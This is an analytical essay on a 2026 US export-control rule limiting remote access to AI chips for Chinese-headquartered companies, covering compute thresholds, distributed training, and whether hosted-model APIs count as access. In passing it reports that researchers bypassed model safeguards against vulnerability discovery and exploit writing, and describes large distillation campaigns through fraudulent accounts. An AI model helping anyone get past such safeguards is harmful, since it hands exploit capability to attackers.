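John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule the day BIS announced it. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step that would close loopholes China had exploited for years and help protect America's lead in AI. He added that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Section 744.24 is not quite that strict, since it lets BIS approve large rentals and does not cover smaller ones.

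Part of the surprise was that BIS had not written the rule. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. The authorship does not affect the rule's legal force. But BIS's licensing staff will have to decide what counts as a recommender system or a linked data center, and companies would normally expect the people who drafted those terms to explain them.

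Companies reacted before BIS had decided any of these questions. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

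Selling may not be easy, because the new license requirement for the five countries covers transfers within them as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian operator that found a local buyer would probably need a license for the sale. A sale to an American buyer would not need one, provided someone filed the reports.

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about five times the reported hardware cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, though cloud contracts and hardware are not directly comparable. The figure warrants some caution because it combines canceled business with business that may resume once BIS grants licenses, and because it comes from a firm that sells its own data on the chip market.

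It is also hard to tell how much of the disruption section 744.24 caused. The halt in shipments to four named countries looks more like a response to the license requirement for those countries, which applies to a Malaysian bank's servers as much as to ByteDance's. The loans and the operators' attempts to sell are more closely connected to Chinese tenants, but both requirements affect those operators.

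Nscale is a clearer example because Norway and Iceland are not on the list of five. Faisal reports that ByteDance once provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue, and that the company was preparing for a $35 billion stock market listing when the rule came out. Nscale now has to tell investors that its largest customer depends on a license that BIS may refuse. It had not lost the business by late November, and BIS may well approve the license after a case-by-case review. But a lender considering a similar project would have to plan for the possible loss of most of the revenue in February.

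SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to adapt by training more of their models in China and running them overseas. The rule doesn't treat running models more leniently than training them, so any advantage of this split would have to be practical. A lab can serve customers from copies of a model in many small, separate data centers, each below the threshold, whereas a large training run needs its chips close together.

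Nanos and colleagues also doubt that renting was the whole problem, because they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have physically ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China. Some of the difference has legal explanations, since China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went next, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anybody may sell to China. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. Section 744.24 doesn't directly address the chips already being smuggled, because sending them to China without a license was already illegal, but smuggling will become more profitable if renting becomes harder.

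## What the threshold of 12 million catches

Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips a customer can rent within the limit. The results below are calculated from NVIDIA's specifications and are not BIS figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB200 GPU | 40,000 | 300 |
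| GB300 GPU | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin GPU (2026) | 140,000 | 85 |

The license requirement starts above the threshold, so 300 GB200 GPUs don't need a license and 301 do. Customers who rent on this scale usually take whole machines. Four GB200 racks, with 288 GPUs, come to 11,520,000 TPP, and a fifth would exceed the threshold. INF's cluster in Jakarta, at about 92 million TPP, is nearly eight times the threshold. Without a license, Indosat could have rented only four of the 32 racks to INF.

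The GB300, a later version of the GB200, is no faster with 8-bit numbers but 50% faster with 4-bit ones. Its TPP is higher because BIS counts whichever bit length gives the highest result. A lab that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore gets a third less computing power within the threshold if it rents GB300s instead of GB200s.

A single rack of Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, comes close to the threshold. Each chip has a TPP of 140,000 at the 4-bit speed NVIDIA gives for training, so a rack of 72 totals about 10 million. NVIDIA also gives a higher 4-bit speed for inference. If BIS treated that speed as the chip's peak, one rack would total 14.4 million and exceed the threshold.

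### How large a model 300 GPUs can train

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives trillions of operations per second. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second at peak. At 40 percent of peak, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. With 8-bit numbers, they perform twice as many.

The table compares this with two Chinese models, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. GLM-5, which the Beijing company Zhipu released in February 2026, uses 40 billion and was trained on 28.5 trillion. The last row is the reporting threshold from Biden's 2023 order. The times are rough calculations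 that assume 40 percent of peak speed and leave out later stages of training.

| Training run | Operations | 300 GB200 GPUs, 16-bit | 300 GB200 GPUs, 8-bit | INF's 2,304 GPUs, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 2 months | 8 days |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 9 months | 4 months | 17 days |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 8 months |

We can check the first row against DeepSeek's own records. The company reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same TPP. The threshold allows at most 757 H800s, which would take about five months to do the same work. DeepSeek used 2,048, which total 32 million TPP. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and reached only about 17 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak, so the 8-bit times in the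 table are probably too short.

A Chinese lab could therefore train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 without anyone needing a license, if it could wait several months. But the final run is a small part of the work. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about 12 percent of MiniMax's research compute. If the same share held here, a lab with only 300 GPUs would need nearly three years for the experiments and the 16-bit run together. A lab with chips in China could do the experiments there and rent GPUs only for the final run.

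The threshold leaves more room for inference. A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations to generate a token. At a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed, 300 GPUs would produce about 2 million tokens per second, enough for 40,000 agents generating 50 tokens per second each. A customer could use those agents to search software for vulnerabilities, among other things.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given two rather different accounts of what such amounts of compute can do. In January 2025, it described purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year as well below what a company needs to train the most advanced models. In November 2026, it set the limit at less than half that figure and wrote that the new rule addresses computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Better algorithms explain some of the change, since a developer can now do more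 with the same chips, but the inclusion of running models probably explains more. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP is very low for training frontier models but fairly generous for running good ones.

### Whose chips count

BIS could add up the compute in at least three ways:

- Each covered customer's rental separately.
- The rentals of all covered customers in the data center together.
- The whole data center's capacity, once it has any covered customer.

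Summaries of the rule differ on which method it uses. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* gives the threshold as the compute a data center provides to "an entity", which suggests the first method. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies", which fits the second method better. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, writes that the trigger counts processing power "in aggregate across a site", but elsewhere describes the customer as "a China-headquartered company". The phrase "aggregate TPP" doesn't settle the question, because it may mean only that the chips are added together.

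The third method is the least plausible, since BIS is concerned with the compute a data center provides to covered customers, but some readers may have it in mind. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the "low threshold covers almost any AI data center". That is true if all of a data center's GPUs are counted, because few operators would build an AI data center for only 300 GPUs. But under either of the first two methods, a data center with 10,000 GPUs is within the limit if it rents 200 of them to a Chinese company and has no other covered customers.

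Whether BIS counts customers separately or together matters most to small customers. Suppose an operator in Japan rents eight GB200 GPUs to each of 37 Chinese start-ups, for a total of 11,840,000 TPP. A 38th start-up would raise the total to 12,160,000. If BIS counts each customer separately, the operator still doesn't need a license. If it counts them together, the operator needs one because of a customer with eight GPUs, and may turn that customer away. The operator would also have to check who owns every small customer to know which ones count toward the total. That would largely defeat the purpose of a threshold, which is to spare providers from investigating small accounts.

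If BIS counts customers separately, a Chinese parent company could stay under the threshold by having three subsidiaries each rent 250 GPUs in the same building. Where the ultimate parent is headquartered determines whether the subsidiaries are covered, but not whether BIS adds their rentals together. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS dealt with the same problem by treating the ultimate parent as the buyer. Doing the same here would catch the three subsidiaries without catching the 38 unrelated start-ups, so it seems better than either of the simpler methods.

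### Reserved, used and average

TPP doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips, although BIS's phrase "significant volume of computing power" suggests an amount consumed. A customer that rents 301 GB200 GPUs for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 300 for a year does not.

A rule that used annual averages would miss the short, intense rentals that suit training. A lab could rent 3,600 GPUs for one month a year and claim an annual average of 300, but a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's takes less than two weeks on 3,600 GPUs.

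It also matters whether chips count when a customer reserves them or when it uses them. BIS's explanation refers to providing "access", and a customer has access to chips it has reserved even when they are idle. Counting reservations makes sense for a lab that leases racks, and the operator can do it from the contract. But many cloud customers reserve nothing. They start and stop virtual machines as needed, up to a maximum the provider has set for their account. A Chinese online game company might use 50 GPUs on most days and have permission to use 500. If its maximum counts, it is over the threshold all year. If only the GPUs in use count, it goes over whenever it runs more than 300 at once, and the provider would need software to stop it at 300.

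Such a cap isn't hard to build, because providers already enforce account limits. A careful provider's simplest policy would be to cap every covered account at the threshold, or lower if BIS adds customers together. The provider could then show that nobody had access to more, whichever way BIS counts.

Two customers can also share the same chips. If one Chinese company rents 300 GPUs by day and an unrelated one rents them by night, their contracts add up to 24,000,000 TPP, but the data center never provides more than 12,000,000 at once. Counting chips rather than adding up contracts seems natural, since the license is for the chips.

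### Linked data centers

BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers" as well as within a single data center. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data" as if they were one facility. The firm says a digital link is enough.

Customer 4 in the table of six customers, the AI lab with 250 GPUs at each of four sites, is a test case for this definition. Each site provides 10,000,000 TPP, which is within the threshold, but together they provide 40,000,000. The definition could depend either on the operator's network, so that sites are linked if the operator runs them as one cloud, or on what the customer does, so that sites are linked if the lab's own software makes them work as one.

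| The lab's arrangement | Linked by the operator's network | Linked by the customer's work |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, four sites in one operator's cloud | License | License |
| One training run, four unrelated operators | No license | License, if whoever handles the chips knows |
| Four separate projects, four sites in one operator's cloud | License | No license |
| Four separate projects, four unrelated operators | No license | No license |

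The first reading is easier to apply, because an operator knows how it has connected its buildings. It fits the phrase "balance workloads", which describes something cloud operators do, and it would rarely require anyone to investigate the customer. But it lets the lab train one model across four operators without a license. It also counts connected sites together even when the lab uses them for four unrelated projects that it could have run in unconnected buildings.

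The second reading addresses the training run directly. The words "including through digital links" give it some support, since any internet connection is a digital link. Its weakness is that an operator may see only encrypted traffic leaving the building.

The definition fits inference better than training. A company that serves a chatbot from several sites keeps a copy of the model at each, and a program called a load balancer sends each request to a site with spare capacity. This setup closely matches the definition's wording about balancing workloads and replicating data. A Chinese lab could spread copies of its model over many small data centers to stay below the threshold, but those sites might well count as one if a single operator connected them.

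Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. Suppose an operator has ten connected sites and rents 100 GPUs at each to one Chinese company, for a total of 40,000,000 TPP. If the operator disconnected the sites, each would provide only 4,000,000 TPP, which is below the threshold. The customer would lose some reliability, because operators connect sites partly so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the service.

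### How well training works across separate sites

A per-site threshold is effective only to the extent that splitting a training run across sites is technically difficult. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next batch.

A rough estimate of what this requires of the lab with four sites assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained using 16-bit numbers and batches of 4 million tokens. Each batch takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations, or about 1.7 × 10^18. The lab's 1,000 GPUs perform about 10^18 operations per second at 40 percent of peak, so they finish a batch in about 1.7 seconds. Each site then has to send about 140 gigabytes of changes, at two bytes per parameter. Doing so every 1.7 seconds takes a connection of more than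 600 gigabits per second, far beyond an ordinary leased line.

Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with much less communication between them. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, up to about 500 in the original experiments. The sites then average the changes to their copies and continue from the shared result. For the lab above, 500 batches take 14 minutes, and sending the 140 gigabytes of changes over a 10-gigabit line takes just under two minutes. If the chips sit idle during the transfer, the lab loses about 12 percent of its time. On a 100-gigabit line it would lose about 1 percent, and it could reduce the loss further by compressing the changes or sending them while the chips keep working.

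Averaging less often can also make the finished model slightly worse. Charles and colleagues at Google (2025) tested this on models of up to 10 billion parameters in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, and found that a well-tuned version of DiLoCo scaled better with model size than ordinary training did. This is a problem for a per-site threshold, because the penalty for splitting training across sites seems to shrink as models become large enough to matter.

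People have also trained models this way outside the laboratory. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents, and kept the chips busy 83 to 96 percent of the time. In 2026 volunteers connected over the internet trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3 took.

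These runs are still much smaller than those of the leading labs, which split training mainly between sites with very fast private connections. Google has trained some of its Gemini models across several data centers over its own network, and under either reading those sites would be linked. But the lab with four sites only needs to train on 1,000 GPUs while appearing to each operator as a customer with 250, and the published results suggest it could do so at a modest cost.

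Splitting rentals across unconnected sites becomes less practical as the total grows. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells would need about 120 sites to stay within the threshold. All the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, about a million H100-equivalents by Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk, would need more than 1,300. A few labs could avoid the rule this way, but the trade as a whole could not unless data centers were built very differently.

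### Renting from several providers

When unrelated companies own the four sites, each company sees only a Chinese customer renting 10,000,000 TPP, so none knows of a rental above the threshold. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge helps only if a provider has ignored a warning sign, such as a customer asking for exactly 300 GPUs and a fast network connection to a competitor's building.

Under the rule, according to Faisal, BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use when a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its ownership. This makes it harder to hide who owns the data center, but four operators could disclose everything about themselves without revealing the lab's total.

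Only the lab is certain to know the total. BIS used that knowledge in the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited a company's purchases from all sellers and had the buyer certify that it was within the limit. An operator could similarly ask a covered customer to state in the contract how much it rents elsewhere. BIS has little power to punish a Chinese lab for lying, but a false statement would protect the operator and give it grounds to cancel the lease. Even honest customers would find this awkward, since the statement would tell each supplier how much they rent from its competitors.

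BIS could also collect the figures itself. If every operator reported its covered customers above, say, 3,000,000 TPP, BIS could add up the figures and tell operators when a customer's total had passed the threshold. These reports would be much less intrusive than the training reports Commerce proposed in 2024, but operators in many countries would still have to give an American agency their customer lists.

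### A lower or a higher number

Changing the threshold would affect fewer types of customer than one might expect. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, with 16-bit training at 40 percent of peak. It also assumes that BIS counts each customer separately, and it leaves out the retailer, which is exempt as long as it only recommends products.

| Threshold (TPP) | GB200 GPUs | Time for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3 | Hypothetical Chinese customers above it |
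|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 | 80 | 16 months | The AI lab, and the split lab at every site |
| 12,000,000 | 300 | 4 months | The AI lab, and the split lab if its sites are linked |
| 26,900,000 | 672 | 2 months | The same |
| 100,000,000 | 2,500 | 15 days | None, unless the lab expands |
| 800,000,000 | 20,000 | 2 days | None |

Two of these levels come from the AI Diffusion Rule, where 3,200,000 TPP triggered a notice to BIS and 26,900,000 was the yearly allowance. The highest is roughly the cluster threshold in Biden's order. That level would catch ByteDance's Malaysian plan and little else for which journalists have reported a chip count.

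Lowering the threshold to 3,200,000 would catch each of the split lab's sites without anyone having to decide whether they are linked. The lab could respond by renting 80 GPUs at each of 13 sites, but it would have to find 13 operators and keep the copies of its model synchronized. The lower threshold would also cover many companies that no one is worried about, because 80 GPUs are enough to run a chatbot for a medium-sized bank or to fine-tune a downloaded model on a hospital group's records.

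Raising the threshold to 26,900,000 would exempt customers with 301 to 672 GPUs, such as a Chinese drug company with 400. It would still cover the lab with 32 racks, INF's cluster and even the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a patient lab could complete a run of that size in two months instead of four, and an unlicensed customer could run more than twice as many agents. The higher threshold looks better if the main concern is training, since finishing in two months rather than four makes little difference to a lab that has already done its experiments. Inference capacity, however, grows with every extra chip, so a concern with inference doesn't point to any obvious threshold.

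Some of the burden of checking hardly depends on where the threshold is set. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want borrowers to prove that they hold American export licenses before they draw money to buy chips. It cites Bloomberg's count of four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest is $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centers, which serves ByteDance, and another is $480 million for Aolani. ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani is about 120 times the threshold, so doubling the threshold would not help that loan.

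A small operator in Japan with a few Chinese tenants needs no license if it stays below the threshold, because the separate license requirement for the five countries does not apply there. It therefore has no license to show its bank and would have to prove instead that its covered tenants add up to less than 12,000,000 TPP, which is difficult while the counting method is in dispute. According to Faisal, the law firm Katten told clients that the main risk is an operator's mix of customers, not its location. A clear counting method would probably help a small operator more than a higher threshold would.

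Operators may also have trouble establishing which tenants are Chinese. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, counting only known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Operators know more about their own tenants than an outside economist does, but they may learn little from a tenant's name, as the example of the Malaysian company with three local directors shows.

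### Whether the number should change

Like the training-run thresholds, a fixed TPP limit goes out of date as chips and algorithms improve. A Chinese insurer that needs only two GB200 racks today would be over the limit with two Rubin racks. BIS would have to raise the limit to keep exempting customers like this.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the number of operations needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, as assumed earlier for training runs, BIS would have to cut the threshold to 4,000,000 TPP in late 2027 and about 1,300,000 in late 2028 to keep the same capability out of reach. The last figure is equivalent to 33 GB200 GPUs, so the rule would by then cover many ordinary businesses.

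Whether BIS should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on the rule's purpose. BIS's explanation lists harms such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. A model that can help with these stays dangerous even as the newest American models improve, so this concern calls for lowering the threshold. Moolenaar, welcoming the rule, spoke of protecting America's lead in AI. That lead is relative, so if the largest American clusters grow tenfold, BIS could raise the threshold a good deal and still leave Chinese renters further behind than before.

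BIS took the relative approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which set rising limits for national operators. Publishing such a schedule lets operators and banks plan, but BIS has to predict the growth of clusters years ahead. Downloadable models also weaken the relative approach, because a customer with 300 GPUs can run a model that somebody else trained on thousands.

Lowering the threshold over time would also be difficult because BIS licenses the chips, not access to them. If BIS cut the limit to 4,000,000 TPP, a Chinese company with 200 GB200 GPUs would immediately exceed it, although nobody had shipped a chip or changed how one was used. Each time BIS lowered the limit, it would have to repeat the 90-day ultimatum it gave operators in November 2026. An operator signing a three-year lease for 200 GPUs would have to plan for possibly needing a license before the lease ended.

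## Whether calling a hosted model counts as access

Customer 5 in the table of six customers is the Chinese software firm, which rents no chips and uses an American company's model through a hosted model API. Suppose the firm uses the model to write code and answer its customers' questions, and the model runs on controlled chips in Japan. The two bills in Congress and the November 2026 rule differ on whether the firm has "access" to those chips.

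### The two bills

The bill the U.S. House passed doesn't limit the kind of service that counts as remote access, so it would let BIS regulate the firm once the commerce secretary made the required finding of serious risk. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists software as a service (SaaS) as an example of what the bill's definition covers, and IAPS agrees that the definition appears to cover SaaS.

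The bill does not say whether the firm would be using the chip or the model when it calls a hosted model. If it is using the chip, a finding could cover the API customers of every model that runs on controlled chips, including a weak translation program. If it is using the model, a finding would cover that model's foreign users whatever hardware it runs on. BIS would then have to treat the model itself as an item under the EAR, and lawyers disagree about whether BIS can do that.

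The Senate version excludes the firm because it covers only IaaS, in which customers run software they choose, and the firm can't do that. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) gives servers, processors and storage as examples of the services covered. Treating the model as the item would not help BIS either, because the Senate version covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the list's entry for model weights.

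One of the harmful uses listed in the Senate bill, "accessing capabilities primarily designed for offensive cyberspace operations", fits badly with this exclusion. A customer could easily get such capabilities from a hosted tool, but the bill would cover the tool only if the customer reached it by renting infrastructure.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule covers data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. On a broad reading, a company that calls a hosted model has indirect access to computing power, because the chips that process its requests are doing work for it. BIS also wants to restrict computing power used to run advanced models, and API providers use their chips to run models.

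On a narrow reading, the firm has access only to the results, because it decides what to ask but not which program the chips run. BIS describes its aim as restricting remote access to "advanced SI semiconductors", and its press release refers to chips and servers. Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions hosted models.

The narrow reading seems better. TPP is a property of chips, and an API customer has no particular chips whose TPP could be added up. The rule also leaves much of BIS's older position in place, according to Wiley. Under that position, a foreigner's use of software on an American server was not an export as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Most API customers meet those conditions.

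Even on the broad reading, an American provider could avoid the rule by answering the firm's requests using chips in Virginia, since the rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. The firm might notice only a slightly longer delay.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, five months before the rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a license for something. The letter was the closest Commerce came to addressing hosted models directly. It concerned models and did not depend on where the chips were.

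Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, researchers had found a way around the safeguards that kept users from using the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

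Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lawyers and analysts disagree about what the letter covered. Mayer Brown interprets it as treating API access as a "release" of the model, contrary to BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. IAPS finds this unclear, because the letter refers to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, which could refer only to the model's weights (its learned parameters). Anthropic evidently assumed that the letter covered API calls, but a company facing penalties has good reason to adopt the strictest interpretation.

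They also disagree about whether Commerce had the power to control API calls. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

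Commerce would likely point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a user can copy the model's abilities that way, access might amount to release. The essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, but the EAR still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good argument about the wording of the EAR, but it describes the risk less well, because AI companies report large-scale distillation.

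Law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether the model has been released, since the user certainly receives the answer. But the letter named models and did not identify any such answers. The theory also wouldn't cover most of what the software firm does, and a provider applying it would have to examine each answer.

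Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly be considering a remote-access bill if BIS already had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later without conceding that it had exceeded its authority. Providers still have a 2014 opinion that using software in the cloud is not an export, though Commerce seems to have assumed in the withdrawn letter that it can be.

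### Other kinds of hosted service

So far the firm has used the provider's own model. Many providers also host open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The table assumes that the commerce secretary has made the finding each bill requires.

| What the firm uses | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model, on shared chips | Yes | No | Probably not |
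| An open-weight model, on shared chips | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An open-weight model, on chips reserved for the firm | Yes | Probably not | Probably, above the threshold |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Yes | No | Unclear |

A provider that hosts an open-weight model supplies little besides computing power, since the firm could download the same model and run it elsewhere. A control on computing power is therefore more relevant to an open-weight model than to a closed one, which the firm can get only from its developer or a partner.

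How the provider assigns its chips probably matters more than who made the model. If a provider reserves 320 GB200 GPUs for a firm's copy of an open-weight model, the firm has 12,800,000 TPP to itself. The provider still installs the software, but the arrangement is close to an ordinary rental. If APIs were exempt regardless of how the chips were assigned, a cloud company could rent out whole racks as "hosted models" and let the customer choose the model.

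Fine-tuning is harder to classify. The firm uploads examples, and the provider uses them to adjust the model's parameters. BIS's May 2025 statement would count this as training. The firm has more influence over the result than someone who only sends prompts, but it doesn't control the chips and can usually use the adjusted model only through the API.

The amount of compute is also small. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. With 8-bit numbers and at 40 percent of peak speed, eight GB200 GPUs could do this in about ten hours, and 301 could do it in about 17 minutes. The threshold is 300 GPUs, so if the job counted as access, the provider might need a license for the 17-minute run but not for the ten-hour one, even though the firm would get the same model.

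### Converting tokens into TPP

If BIS did count API use, a provider could estimate how much of its computing power a customer takes up. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per active parameter, meaning one that it uses for that token. The customer's average share in TPP is then:

TPP = (2 × N × T × b) / (86,400 × u × 10^12)

N is the number of active parameters, T is the number of tokens per day, b is the bit length, and u is utilization, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the model achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and TPP counts operations in trillions.

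A customer that uses a billion tokens a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^20 operations a day. With 8-bit numbers and 20 percent utilization, the customer's share is about 93,000 TPP, or a little over two GB200 GPUs. The customer would have to use about 130 billion tokens a day to reach 12,000,000 TPP.

Few software firms would reach the threshold. A firm with 2,000 programmers, each using 5 million tokens a day through a coding assistant, would use 10 billion tokens a day, or about 926,000 TPP. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a customer at the threshold would pay about $95 million a year.

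The result changes a lot with the assumptions. In each row of the next table, one of them differs from the example.

| Assumption | Tokens per day to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 130 billion |
| 5 percent utilization | 32 billion |
| All requests arrive within eight hours | 43 billion |
| 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3 | 350 billion |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 13 billion |

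The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to everything before it, which becomes considerable in long documents. It also omits caching, in which a provider stores its calculations for text that a customer sends repeatedly instead of redoing them. A chip usually works more efficiently when reading a prompt than when writing an answer, so two customers with the same number of tokens can take up quite different amounts of hardware.

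Memory is the largest omission. A model with 100 billion active parameters might have a trillion in total, which take up a terabyte at 8 bits each, more than five GB200 GPUs can hold. A customer whose share is "two GPUs" is therefore using a small part of a much larger group of chips, and the share is an accounting figure that does not correspond to two particular GPUs.

The provider also has to know whose tokens to count. If BIS adds up all covered customers in a data center, thirteen firms with 2,000 programmers each would together pass the threshold, although none would be near it alone. A company that resells access to the model would know its own customers but probably not the number of active parameters or the utilization, which developers tend to keep secret.

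### The case for leaving APIs out

An API customer can't use the chips to train a model from scratch. It can't change the program or download the weights, and it loses the service as soon as the provider closes its account.

API use is also widespread and mostly ordinary. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting cloud software grow quickly without companies having to treat each customer interaction as a possible export. The alternative can be very disruptive, as in the June 2026 shutdown, when American users also lost the models because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users quickly enough. A headquarters test would affect far fewer people than a test covering every foreigner, but providers would still have to find out who owns thousands of small business accounts.

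Foreign customers might also turn to Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so many firms would lose little by switching. The Chinese software firm would then pay a Chinese developer instead of an American one. A German carmaker wouldn't need a license under a headquarters test, but after June 2026 it might worry about relying on a service that Washington can interrupt without warning. Axios reports that the loss of the two models created uncertainty among American allies and weakened their cyber capabilities.

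### The case for including them, and copied models

The main argument for including APIs is that a capable model can be more dangerous than the chips it runs on. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network may need only a model that can find the vulnerability. A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP wouldn't stop them, because a billion tokens a day is enough for a good deal of hacking and, in the example above, takes little more than two GPUs. The argument supports controls on particular models, or on what providers let people do with them, much better than it supports counting API use as compute.

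The same is true of distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on skills such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The same month, Google reported detecting a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

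The companies' counts include only what they detected, so the true totals may be higher. The counts also don't show how much the copying helped, which depends on what the other developers did with the answers. A few well-chosen exchanges may help more than millions of routine ones.

But the figures do show that copying requires little compute. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, they totaled 160 billion tokens. Processing them over 90 days on the model in the example would take about 165,000 TPP, or four GB200 GPUs. The threshold is more than 70 times as high. A limit low enough to stop such copying would cover a great many ordinary businesses, and copiers could still divide the work among fraudulent accounts.

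Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at patterns across accounts, which a provider can do without knowing each customer's TPP. It also had a reason to look, because the copying threatened its business. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has less reason to look, because copying is hardly a concern when anyone can download the model.

### Controls on weights and models

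The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of large closed models, including certain weights produced abroad, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. In the rule, BIS also warned American cloud providers that if they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and handed over the weights, the subsidiary could pass them to its parent.

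The Chinese software firm would not have needed a license under this control, because it never receives any weights. The control was meant to prevent someone from obtaining the whole model and running it without the developer's safeguards. Its threshold of 10^26 operations would also have missed many strong models by 2026, including most of that year's Claude models, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

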